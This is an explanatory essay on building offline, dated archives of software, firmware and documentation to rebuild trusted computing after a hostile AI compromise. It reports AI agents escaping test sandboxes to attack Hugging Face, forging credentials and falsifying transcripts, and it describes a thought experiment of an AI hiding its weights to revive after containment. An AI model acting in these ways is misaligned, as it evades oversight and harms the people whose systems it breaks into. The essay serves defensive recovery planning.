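# Offline archives of trusted software and hardware for rebuilding after a hostile AI

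## What a recovery archive is for

A recovery archive is a store of software, documents and hardware that people keep so they can rebuild working computers after an attack makes the existing ones untrustworthy. Its strict form, a recovery seed, lets them rebuild trusted computing without using anything from the compromised world. The attacker considered here is a hostile AI, an AI system that acts against human control, can break into computers, and may still be active during the recovery.

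Repairing a computer after a virus normally depends on other networked computers being trustworthy. An administrator wipes the infected disk, downloads a fresh operating system from its maker, installs the latest updates and restores the lost files from an online backup. If a hostile AI had spent months spreading through much of the world's computing, the download server, the update service, the backup and the administrator's own laptop would all be suspect. Most of them might well be untouched, but nobody could tell which, and the programs for checking would run on the same suspect machines.

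The software and hardware needed for rebuilding have to be stored before the attack, in a place the attacker cannot write to, because a copy made afterwards would include any changes the attacker had made.

### What there is to trust in a computer

Programmers write source code, which people can read and, with enough effort, check for hidden functions. A processor cannot run source code directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions. Binaries are far harder to inspect, and a corrupted compiler can insert code that appears nowhere in the source. Rebuilding from an archive of source code alone would therefore still require a trustworthy compiler from somewhere else.

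Firmware sits below all this. It is the software stored in chips on the motherboard, disk drive, network card and other parts, and some of it runs before the operating system starts. Wiping the disk and reinstalling everything on it doesn't remove an attacker's changes to the firmware.

A backup is a second copy of data, kept so the owner can recover it after a loss. A golden image is a complete, preconfigured copy of a system disk that an administrator can use to install many machines. This saves a lot of time, but if the image contains a hidden implant, every machine installed from it will too. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system or copy and other computers.

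Digests and digital signatures help people check whether a file is the right one. A digest is a short number that a hash function computes from the file, and in practice any change to the file changes the digest. Someone who wrote a digest on paper years ago can recompute it today and compare the two. To create a digital signature, the maker of a program signs its digest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file.

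Both tools can show that the file is authentic, meaning identical to what its makers released, but not that it is safe. If an intruder was already at work on the makers' own machines, the makers will have signed the intruder's additions too. A thief who has the secret key can sign anything. Known-good is a stronger description. It means that people believe, on evidence they can state, that the software is both unaltered and free of malicious content. A recovery seed needs known-good software, and most of the difficulty in building one comes from finding evidence that authentic software is also free of malicious content.

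### Backups, preservation archives and recovery seeds

Organisations already keep many copies, but those collections serve different purposes from a recovery archive and can't substitute for one.

An ordinary backup restores one organisation's data after a disk failure, an accidental deletion or a ransomware attack (in which criminal software encrypts files and demands payment). The organisation wants the newest copy possible, because it loses any work done since the last backup. Its recovery plan usually assumes that it can get computers, operating systems and installers from somewhere else. That assumption fails in recovery from a hostile AI, and newer copies are riskier because the attacker is more likely to have tampered with them.

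A preservation archive saves culture. Its keepers want it to cover a wide range of material and last a long time, so that a historian in a few centuries can see what people wrote. A program can be preserved in that sense even if nobody can compile it because the archive left out the compiler, a library the program calls, or the machine it ran on.

A recovery seed restores trust in computer systems. It can be much smaller than a backup or a general software archive, since it does not need payroll records, photographs or every program ever published. But it must form a dependency closure, which is a collection that contains everything its members need to be built, installed and run, because missing pieces cannot be downloaded during recovery.

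A seed does not replace backups. A hospital that rebuilt all its computers from a seed would have trustworthy machines with no patient records on them. It would have to restore its data from backups and, because those might carry something hostile, use the new machines to inspect them.

### Containment, neutralisation, recovery

Most AI safety work aims to keep AI systems under control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) assumes that control has been lost and works out what would follow. It uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Recovery plans make sense only when regaining control is possible. Cases where it is impossible have to be prevented, or made recoverable by hardening systems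 beforehand.

The response begins with containment, which means cutting the AI off from what it needs to operate. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. Containment has to stop the AI from acting freely but doesn't have to destroy it. The mildest measures isolate particular systems, up to a single data centre. The next level restricts networks and shuts down whole groups of computers. The most extreme measure is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power, which would probably harm billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water.

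Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that measures such as firewalls and malware detection may be insufficient, and that containment could fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. There is also no single machine to switch off, because strong AI systems run across many computers at once (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*).

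Threat neutralisation follows containment and means removing the AI before anyone lifts the restrictions. Gruetzemacher makes it a separate step because lifting them too early undoes the containment. In the paper's example, an AI splits its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) into pieces before it is contained and hides them on consumer devices. It also leaves a small program that monitors the news and private messages for signs that the emergency is easing. When those signs appear, the program restarts the AI across the devices, with information about how its first attempt failed.

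This is a thought experiment, and Gruetzemacher grants that such a revived system might be hopelessly slow. But the danger doesn't depend on a full revival. It would be much simpler to leave behind a dormant program that waits for rebuilt machines to come online and then infects them. People will want to reconnect in the quiet period after a successful containment, when such a program could still be waiting.

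People rebuilding after an attack would have to deal with the risk that the hostile AI was still hiding. One proposal is to use a second AI to hunt the first, though Gruetzemacher notes that it would probably have to be just as unconstrained. Another is to leave restrictions in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but keeping networks and consumer devices disconnected. The AI would probably stay silent, and the temptation to switch things back on would be strong. The remaining option is to completely replace the network and computing infrastructure, which Gruetzemacher says would give "nearly complete confidence" that the threat was gone. He also thinks nobody is likely to do this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

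That judgement looks right, and it affects what an archive should aim to do. Replacing the world's computers would mean making billions of new chips and routers, far more than any archive could hold. A partial replacement is easier to imagine. Grid control rooms, hospitals, telephone exchanges and payment systems would come back first, on equipment that somebody has reason to trust, while everything else waited or stayed offline. Both kinds of replacement need the seed, because even a new router can't be trusted if it fetches its first update from a compromised server. They differ mostly in how much hardware has to go with the seed.

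Recovery, the last stage, can start once containment holds, but Gruetzemacher expects it to be much easier after full neutralisation. The paper puts governance, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains first in the queue, and warns that even a few days without digital infrastructure could cause severe shortages. Damage from the containment measures keeps growing for as long as neutralisation takes. So an archive that needs a year of expert work before it yields a running computer would be competing with people who want to plug the old machines back in this week. (Gruetzemacher also argues that visible preparation might deter a hostile AI, which bears on whether an archive is worth its price.)

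### The break-ins of 2026

Nothing on that scale has happened, but in the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into real companies' systems without any human directing the attacks. The clean-up gives some idea of what rebuilding involves.

The attacks began at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, environments meant to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they could install software packages from an internal repository that was supposed to supply safe software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that repository to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

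Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents' messages and reasoning on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the repository as an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Hugging Face thought the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, and nobody found a plan to seize control of anything.

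The agents still reached Hugging Face's production systems and private code. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counts about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. In one private repository, they submitted altered source code as a draft change, which never entered a release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company verified its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) as clean.

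On July 9, agents inside OpenAI's own systems tampered with the package repository so that it held an image they had made under a trusted image's name. Any machine that requested the trusted image could have received theirs, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A digest of the genuine image, recorded earlier and kept elsewhere, would have exposed the swap, which could not be detected from the name.

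Then on July 19 agents running on a different model found signing-key material and forging code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the same repository. They used these to issue themselves new administrator credentials, which the system accepted. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, interprets the whole affair as three successive groups of agents, each wiped out, with later groups building on what earlier ones had left. "Civilizations" overstates what happened, but Patel is right that the remains mattered. The incident is a small, real example of a risk similar to Gruetzemacher's dormant copy, although here no program had to stay dormant because the stored files were enough for new agents to regain access.

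The agents also interfered with the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found that some had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Even if OpenAI is right, the attempts are a reason not to accept a suspect machine's own logs as proof that a copy is intact.

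OpenAI also traced the agents to two outside services. On Modal, a cloud computing service, they took over a customer's application and launched attacks from it, but Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. On a platform for storing software packages, which OpenAI does not name, they used one customer's account, whose login details were already exposed on the internet. They kept stolen credentials and attack tools there, and on July 13 they uploaded a malicious package. OpenAI's internal repository fetched the package and stored it as ordinary software. A flaw in how the repository processed such packages then let the agents run their own code on the repository and take its signing key. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the storage platform beyond the use of that one account. People assembling an archive also copy from package repositories, and a package's presence in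 one is no evidence that it is harmless.

Both OpenAI and Hugging Face cleaned up largely by rebuilding. Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. This work covered about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of reporting by The Register. The agents had scattered fragments of test material that looked very like rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence). Where staff could not tell these fragments from real rootkits, they rebuilt the system from a clean image. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists two of these measures among those that worked: replacing credentials in bulk and immutable infrastructure, which means replacing servers from a fixed image instead of repairing them in place. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew to be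 compromised and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its database and its storage.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but they unexpectedly blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. It advises others to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

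These incidents were limited, and the companies could recover from them. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion within days. Its staff could install from clean images, call outside specialists and download a model because the rest of the world's computing still worked normally. A recovery seed is for cases in which responders can't assume they will have any of that.

### Four tests for an archive

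Four questions decide whether a given collection could serve as a recovery seed.

1. Could the attacker have altered it? The answer depends on when someone made the copy and on who or what has been able to write to it since. A promise by the storage software to refuse changes counts for less than a disk in a locked room, because an attacker may be able to break the software.
2. Is it complete? Someone should be able to go from the contents of the archive to a running, useful computer without fetching anything from outside. That includes compilers and firmware, as well as the instructions, which people tend to forget because they normally look them up online.
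3. Can it be checked? The people opening the archive need evidence that the contents are what the label claims, such as digests held by several independent custodians, and some grounds for believing that the original software was harmless. They also need a trustworthy machine on which to do the checking.
4. Can it be used? Readers for the storage media have to exist and work, the software has to run on hardware that people can actually get, and somebody has to know how to do it in the time available.

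An old copy is less likely to contain the attacker's work, but it may not run on any machine now on site, and it lacks every security fix issued since it was made. Sealing a copy in a remote vault makes it harder to alter but also harder to test.

Hugging Face's clean images would have done well on the last three questions. They were complete enough for the job, the company could verify its software, and its staff put the images to use within days. The company would have done less well on the first question, because the agents had already reached its source code and submitted a change to it. It could compare and inspect its software because the intrusion had lasted days and left many traces. If an attacker had hidden its work and kept its access for months, both the images and the records used to check them would have been in doubt.

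## Choosing the date of the copy

Hugging Face could rebuild because it had clean images and knew roughly when the agents had arrived. Someone assembling a recovery seed has no such date and must decide now which year's software to store, for an attack that may come later or may already have begun.

An older copy is less likely to contain the attacker's work, but it lacks later security fixes and the programs, called drivers, that operate newer hardware.

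A file's release date is easy to confuse with the date the archivist moved a copy beyond an attacker's reach. If someone downloads a 2022 release in December 2026, the file has spent four years on a networked server where an intruder could have replaced it. It counts as a 2022 copy only if other evidence, such as a digest recorded in 2022 and kept elsewhere, shows that it is unchanged. A disk written in 2022 and left in a drawer needs much less supporting evidence.

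### How long intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is the time between an intrusion and its discovery. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for other organisations, publishes figures every year. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations in 2025 and puts the global median at 14 days, up from 11. For espionage the median was 122 days. The longest figure given is nearly 400 days, for intruders using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (hidden way back into a system) that runs in the memory of network appliances and routinely survives reboots and clean-up. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the median largely to such intruders, who settle in routers and similar equipment at the edge of a network, where monitoring software is rare.

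The 14-day median is a poor basis for planning an archive because it includes many attacks by criminals who want to be noticed, such as ransomware gangs, whose dwell time ends when they demand payment. The espionage figure is a better guide to attackers who want to stay hidden, but it also covers only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered.

A hostile AI might wait much longer than human spies do. It has no manager asking for results, and if copies of it sat in many places, losing one would matter little. Its dwell time in an organisation's own systems might also matter less than its dwell time in the tools used to build the organisation's software. If the AI had entered a compiler project two years before it entered anything else, two years of software built with that compiler would be suspect, even if the AI had reached the organisation itself only recently.

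Nobody has measured the dwell time of an AI that is trying to stay hidden. The little evidence from real AI intrusions suggests short dwell times, since Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, but those agents had no reason to wait. Any planning figure is therefore a guess, and it is safer to guess high.

### What a retention schedule leaves

Suppose an organisation keeps daily copies for 30 days and monthly copies for 24 months. If investigators find that an intrusion began 200 days ago, every copy made since then is suspect.

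That rules out all 30 daily copies. The monthly copies are about 30.4 days apart, so the number of suspect ones depends on the age of the newest. If the newest is 10 days old, the seven most recent are 10, 40, 71, 101, 132, 162 and 192 days old. All seven are suspect, and the newest clean copy is 223 days old. If the newest monthly copy is 25 days old, six are suspect and the newest clean copy is 207 days old.

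If the dwell time is D days and copies are made s days apart, the newest clean copy is between D and D + s days old, or roughly 200 to 230 days here. Such a copy exists only if the schedule keeps copies that long.

If the dwell time is three years, this schedule leaves no clean copy, because its oldest monthly copy is only about two years old. Keeping at least four yearly copies would solve the problem. The three newest would be less than three years old and therefore suspect, but the fourth would be three to four years old.

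| Dwell time | Suspect daily copies (of 30) | Suspect monthly copies (of 24) | Age of the newest clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 14 | 0 or 1 | about 14 days |
| 122 days | 30 | 4 or 5 | 122 to 152 days |
| 200 days | 30 | 6 or 7 | 200 to 230 days |
| 400 days | 30 | 13 or 14 | 400 to 430 days |
| 3 years | 30 | 24 | none, or 3 to 4 years with yearly copies |

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of when the intrusion began. Investigators make that estimate from logs, and Kutscher warns that if organisations keep logs for the standard 90 days, they cannot see how a BRICKSTORM intruder first got in. With 90 days of logs, an investigator facing a 400-day intrusion can establish only that it is at least 90 days old. Someone who treated 90 days as the dwell time would restore a copy three or four months old, which the attacker had most of a year to contaminate.

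In *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery*, Chiu (2026) reviews how manufacturers recover from ransomware. Chiu uses the term "backup over-trust" for cases where responders assume that the newest available backup is clean and don't verify it. Chiu recommends choosing a restore point by how clean it is, whether its parts are consistent with one another and how good the evidence is, as well as how recent it is.

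### Whether anyone can name a cut-off date

The cut-off date is the date after which people should stop presuming that software or hardware is free of the hostile AI's influence. After an attack, investigators would try to set this date from forensic evidence, which is difficult for the reasons just described. Before an attack, about the only method is to estimate when AI systems first became capable of this kind of damage and presume that anything older is free of the AI's influence.

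AI that can reliably break into well-defended systems by itself seems to date from 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether two Anthropic models could turn flaws in the Firefox 147 browser into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 181 times. An archivist might set the cut-off at the end of 2025, or a year earlier to allow for models that companies had built but not released.

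That presumption could be wrong, because companies may be slow to notice a jump in their own models' abilities. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors its data on the pace of AI development arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. The presumption also covers only AI. People had put malicious code into widely used software before then, as with the xz backdoor of 2024, and a hostile AI could use such a backdoor.

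An archivist can therefore only estimate the cut-off date, and should expect later evidence to change it. Evidence for an earlier date would be the most damaging.

### Written by AI, or tampered with

A stricter archivist might want to exclude all AI-written code, but this is becoming hard to do with recent software. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's share prospectus, cited in Montoro (2026), *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. Montoro notes that Anthropic does not define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes. The company also does not state how much of this code goes into use without human edits. Anthropic probably uses AI for much more of its code than do the volunteers who maintain, say, a file-compression library.

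AI authorship is different from tampering. If an engineer asks Claude for a function, reads the result and ships it, the function is authentic software even though a machine wrote it. It may contain mistakes, as human code does. Tampering means changing software against the wishes of the people responsible for it. A photo caption in Europa Press mentions a recent warning from Cursor, which makes a code editor, about a maliciously modified version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. It made no difference to users whether a person or a model had written the original.

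The distinction breaks down if the hostile AI is a model that companies use for programming. Without breaking in anywhere, it could put a subtle weakness into code that its users had requested, approved and signed, and checking digests and access logs would reveal nothing irregular. Human review would be the main defence, but people cannot review the growing volume of code with the same care. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, and Montoro reports that each contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

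This is a good reason to prefer older copies, but it doesn't set an exact cutoff date. AI's share of new code has risen gradually and at different speeds in different projects, and it is often impossible to tell afterwards which lines a model wrote.

### What a pre-2023 layer would and would not buy

A layer is a set of software that an archivist copies as of one date and stores as a unit. The end of 2022 is a natural cutoff because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Human programmers had written nearly all the code in use by then, although GitHub had been selling its Copilot coding assistant since June. No AI system of the time could have planned and carried out a long, hidden intrusion. This cutoff provides the strongest evidence a date alone can provide that a hostile coding assistant did not tamper with the software.

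An old copy would not protect against backdoors that people had already planted. Both the release and the copy itself must date from the chosen period, so someone starting today would need to find disks from then, or old releases with digests recorded at the time. A few collections already exist, including GitHub's Arctic snapshot of 2020.

The software would also be badly out of date. Most servers run Linux, an open-source operating system whose core program, the kernel, controls the hardware. The newest long-term kernel that such a layer could hold is 6.1, from December 2022. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied 6,464 kernel CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and found 3,249 of them in the 6.1 series. Many are minor, because the kernel team assigns a number to any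 fix for a weakness or an unexpected result, but a copy of 6.1 from its first month lacks all later fixes.

An old copy would also run poorly on a laptop from 2026, because developers wrote its drivers before the laptop's wireless and graphics chips existed. New copies can lack support for old hardware. TechSpot reports that in 2026 kernel maintainers removed a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an early digital telephone standard. An archivist should therefore test each layer on machines of about the same age, and preferably store some of those machines with it.

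### Old flaws that AI has now found

After 2026, a long history of heavy use is much weaker evidence that software is safe. Before then, it was reasonable to think such software was fairly safe because people had had years to find its mistakes.

Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview search open-source projects, telling it little more than to find a vulnerability. They report thousands of flaws that the model rated as high or critical in severity. Human experts checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network, and the thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total. In FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses, the model found a flaw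 that had existed since 2010 and came from a mistake made in 2003.

*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes another flaw from 2003, in the code that Linux uses to share files over a network. When the server refuses a request to lock a file, it writes a reply of up to 1,056 bytes into a 112-byte buffer. An attacker can use this to overwrite the kernel's memory.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single automated run that confirmed 948 Linux flaws and wrote patches for them. Each flaw lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw (Kovacs, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, 2026). The system had identified 1,724 kernel flaws in all (Slashdot, *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws*, 2026). Before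 that run, the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release had already risen from around 500 to nearly 2,000 as people used AI models to examine the code, though most were low-priority and often in old or obscure drivers (Slashdot, *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, 2026).

Pebblebed, a venture capital firm, analysed 9,876 fixed kernel bugs and found a median lifetime of one year, a mean of 2.8 years and a maximum of 20.7 years. These figures leave out bugs that nobody had found yet, so they probably understate how long the best-hidden ones last.

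Using an older copy does not avoid long-lived flaws. The OpenBSD bug is in copies from both 2010 and 2020. A frozen copy never gains new flaws, but attackers learn about more of its existing ones every year, and they can use each published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Mozilla repaired all the flaws from the Firefox experiment in version 148, so a frozen copy of version 147 will always be vulnerable to those exploits. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working exploits.

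One compromise is to archive the latest update of an old long-term version, which has fewer new features and should have all the important fixes, though some are missing in practice. Przymus and colleagues found that developers fix newer kernels sooner while older ones keep unresolved CVEs, and that the severity of a flaw was almost unrelated to how quickly they fixed it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses the same gap in other projects, where a fix exists in the main code but not in a released version. Such gaps used to be very hard to find, but both attackers and defenders can now find them easily.

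Timing the copy to catch the repairs is difficult too. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. A copy from that month would miss most of the repairs, even though it would already fall after a cautious cut-off date. Even the newest software is exposed, since Kutscher estimates that attackers begin exploiting a vulnerability an average of seven days before its patch comes out.

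OpenAI's system wrote the patches for those 948 flaws, so anyone who wants them has to accept AI-written code from late 2026, although human researchers reviewed the findings first. An archivist can avoid this by keeping an older version of the software and storing the fixes separately, as source code that people can read before applying it. Fixes tend to be short, and Przymus and colleagues found that they are typically narrower and simpler than the changes that introduce vulnerabilities. Reading a thousand fixes would still take experts a long time, so they should begin with the flaws an attacker could reach.

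Whether frozen software is good enough depends on how people use the machine. The 948 Linux flaws help only someone who can already run a program on it, so they matter little on a disconnected computer that one trusted person uses to compile trusted source code. An attacker needs a network connection to use the OpenBSD flaw or the file-sharing one. The FFmpeg flaw could affect a disconnected machine if somebody opened a video from the compromised world on it, though Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. Frozen software is therefore good enough for rebuilding tools offline, but anyone who restores it from the archive and connects it to a live network will need to take precautions.

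### Keep several layers

No single date provides both clean software and current fixes, so the archive should hold several dated layers, such as one from before 2023, one from the end of 2025 and a new one every year after that. The old layers would supply compilers and basic tools that AI had little chance to influence, and the newer ones would supply drivers and fixes. People could also use an old layer to examine a newer one by reading only the differences between them.

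Nobody should overwrite a layer, even one that looks obsolete, because people will need the oldest layer if investigators discover that the attacker arrived earlier than they thought. Backup software normally deletes the oldest copy to make room for the newest. In the three-year example, this destroyed the copies that the organisation turned out to need.

Each layer also needs a written record of the evidence for trusting it. Chiu proposes that factories document where a restore point came from, whether an attacker had compromised it and how it performed in tests. For a software layer, the record should list each item's release date, copying date, source and digest, who copied it, which custodians hold the digest, and which machine it last ran on. Archivists should add later discoveries as new dated entries without changing the old ones. If they learn in 2029 that someone corrupted a library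 in 2025, they can mark it as suspect in every layer that contains it, along with anything its users built with it, and keep using the rest.

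## Choosing what to archive

Each dated layer has to contain everything people need to build a working service from parts. The list is easiest to draw up in roughly the order a machine needs each item, starting when it is switched on.

### From firmware to paper

Firmware runs before the operating system. The archive needs a firmware image for every model of motherboard, disk drive and network card that people expect to use, and the flashing tool that writes the image to the chip. Many flashing tools run only under Windows or from a special start-up disk, so the archive needs copies of Windows and those disks too. A flashing tool that runs on the machine relies on the firmware already there, which an attacker could have altered to report success without writing anything. An external programmer, a cheap device that clips onto the chip and writes to it directly, avoids this problem.

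The boot loader is a small program that finds the operating system on the disk and starts it. Many PCs accept only boot loaders with an approved signature, and an old version can lose its approval when someone finds a flaw in it. An old boot loader may then fail on a newer machine until somebody turns off the signature check, so the instructions should explain how to do that.

A Linux distribution is the obvious choice for the operating system. It combines the kernel with thousands of ready-made programs, called packages. Anyone may copy it, and its source is public. Debian, a distribution run by volunteers, is easy to plan around because it publishes its archive sizes and keeps its old versions.

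Most Linux drivers come with the kernel, but many wireless and graphics chips don't work until the driver loads a firmware file from the manufacturer. Debian keeps these files in a separate section, so a copy of only the main section will lack them. They take up little space. Debian's *mirror_size*, a table of archive sizes on 30 June 2025, lists 1,902 MiB (about 2 GB) of them for Debian 13 (Trixie).

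Compilers, build tools and libraries come next, because without them nobody can apply a fix stored as source code. Libraries are the easiest to forget. *CXXCrafter* (2025) attributed 263 build failures in C and C++ projects to missing libraries, 58 to missing or conflicting tools such as compilers, and 10 to wrong build commands. An archivist who is short of space should therefore drop applications before libraries.

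A group of rebuilt computers also needs network services that most organisations now get from outside providers, including name lookup, address assignment, user accounts, file sharing and a local server for installing packages. It also needs a time server, because machines whose clocks disagree may reject one another's certificates (signed files that prove identity and expire on a set date).

A hospital's database backups may be readable only by the program that wrote them, and sometimes only by the same major version of it. The archive should hold that version, and the hospital should also export its most important tables as plain text.

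Programmable logic controllers, which are small, rugged computers, run pumps, circuit breakers and production lines. Engineers program them with the manufacturer's own software, usually on particular versions of Windows. The archive needs that software, a matching version of Windows, the controller's firmware, the right cable and the site's own project files. A program read back from a controller during recovery is a poor substitute for the project files, because it may lack the names and comments that make it intelligible and it would come from a suspect machine. Public mirrors don't carry any of this, so somebody has to collect it site by site.

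People will also need the manuals they normally look up online. Kiwix, a project that packages websites for offline reading, has many of them. NLUUG in the Netherlands hosts a copy of the Kiwix library, with folders for programming documentation, iFixit repair guides, textbooks and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. To write a driver or attach a programmer, people also need chip datasheets, which describe what each pin and register does. These are harder to get because some manufacturers release them only under a confidentiality agreement.

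Hugging Face advises keeping a vetted AI model ready, and an archive could include one to help tired administrators search manuals and read logs. But nobody can inspect a model's weights for hidden behaviour the way they can inspect source code, and the most helpful models date from around the likely cut-off or later. An archivist who includes one should store it on its own disc. People should run it only on a disconnected machine and should not use code it writes in the systems they rebuild.

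Configuration records hold details that the software itself doesn't, such as network addresses, disk layouts, account structures, and which version ran on which machine. They should also state how each program was built. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, kept no explicit record of which Debian version it had used to build each app. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, had to infer the Debian version from publication dates. When they corrected it by hand for 34 app versions that had failed to build, 20 built successfully.

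Finally, the archive needs paper instructions, because people will need the first steps before any screen works. The instructions should give the order of work, cable diagrams, the expected result of each step, and what to do if that result doesn't appear. Someone who didn't help write them should test them.

### Finding the dependency closure

A list like this always has gaps, because programs depend on other programs, which depend on others in turn. For example, *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) includes the recipe that the package manager Nix uses to build htop, a small tool that shows what a computer is running. The recipe lists htop's source code with its digest, and three dependencies that have dependencies of their own: a library for drawing on text screens, a build tool, and a standard environment that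 supplies the compiler.

An archivist finds the closure by listing the programs people want, adding everything those programs need to build, install and run, and then doing the same for each addition until a round adds nothing new. In symbols, if N(x) is the set of things x needs, the closure of a wanted set W is the smallest set C that contains W and contains N(x) for every x in C.

A computer can quickly find everything a build needs if the packages declare their dependencies. Debian's *Source packages*, a chapter of its policy manual, asks packagers to list the packages a build explicitly requires, but not the ones those require in turn. It also lets them leave out a basic set, called build-essential, that includes the compiler. An archivist who copied only the listed packages would therefore be missing software the build needs.

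The list should identify each item by its digest as well as its web address. Guix, a package manager similar to Nix, does this for all source code. *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (Courtès, Sample and colleagues, 2024) explains that if an address stops working, users can supply the file from anywhere else, and Guix accepts it if the digest matches. A version label identifies code less reliably, because a project can move the label to different code.

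Dependencies disappear quickly when nobody stores them. Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions, published between 2018 and 2026, that F-Droid had once confirmed could be rebuilt as identical files. They succeeded with 15,831, or 83.7%. Missing dependencies caused about 76% of the failures and missing source code another 10%. Older versions failed more often. The researchers had recreated old versions of Debian and fixed awkward cases by hand, so fewer apps would probably build from an ordinary collection of source code. *Unlocking Reproducibility* (2025) describes the same problem in Java, where 10 packages would not build because a dependency was no longer available from Maven Central, a public store of Java libraries.

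Malka and colleagues had far better results with Nix. They rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots dated 2017 to 2023, and at least 99.68% of the packages in each snapshot built successfully. The most likely reason is that the Nix project had kept every package's source and dependencies in its own cache, while the F-Droid builds had to fetch theirs from third parties.

That strongly supports storing all the inputs, but it doesn't show that people could rebuild the whole collection from source, because the researchers built each package separately, using ready-made binaries of its dependencies. An earlier study of Nix, *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (2024), warns of more failures without the cache, particularly where the source has vanished.

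### Testing the closure

Calculating the closure finds only declared dependencies. Finding the others requires building, installing and running everything on a machine that has never had a network connection. An ordinary developer's computer is unsuitable because files left over from earlier downloads can hide gaps in the archive.

1. Take a new or freshly erased machine, remove its wireless card and leave the network cable unplugged.
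2. Install the operating system from the archive, following only the printed instructions.
3. Build each package from source, install the result and make it do its real job. A database should load and return records, for instance.
4. Write down each failure and what was missing. Add the missing item to the archive, erase the machine and start again.
5. Repeat the test with the clock set several years ahead.

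Offline builds commonly fail because a package tries to download something during its own build. A build log posted on the Whonix (2024) forum shows a security package downloading three pieces of code from the internet while it compiled. Debian's policy forbids this, but exempts some of its non-free packages. Without a network connection, such a build normally stops at once with an error that names the missing file, so this is one of the easier gaps in an archive to fix.

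A missing driver can leave the screen blank or the network card undetected. The problem may affect only one model, so people have to repeat the test on every kind of machine they plan to use. The processor can matter too. Guix's *Adventures on the quest for long-term reproducible deployment* reports that Python 3.9 to 3.11 would not build on one recent family of Intel server processors.

Some failures appear only when a certificate expires. Many software builds run tests, and some of those tests use a certificate with a fixed lifetime. In one case on SourceForge, a developer made a test certificate in 2016 that was valid for ten years. The tests would fail from 2026, although the program would still work.

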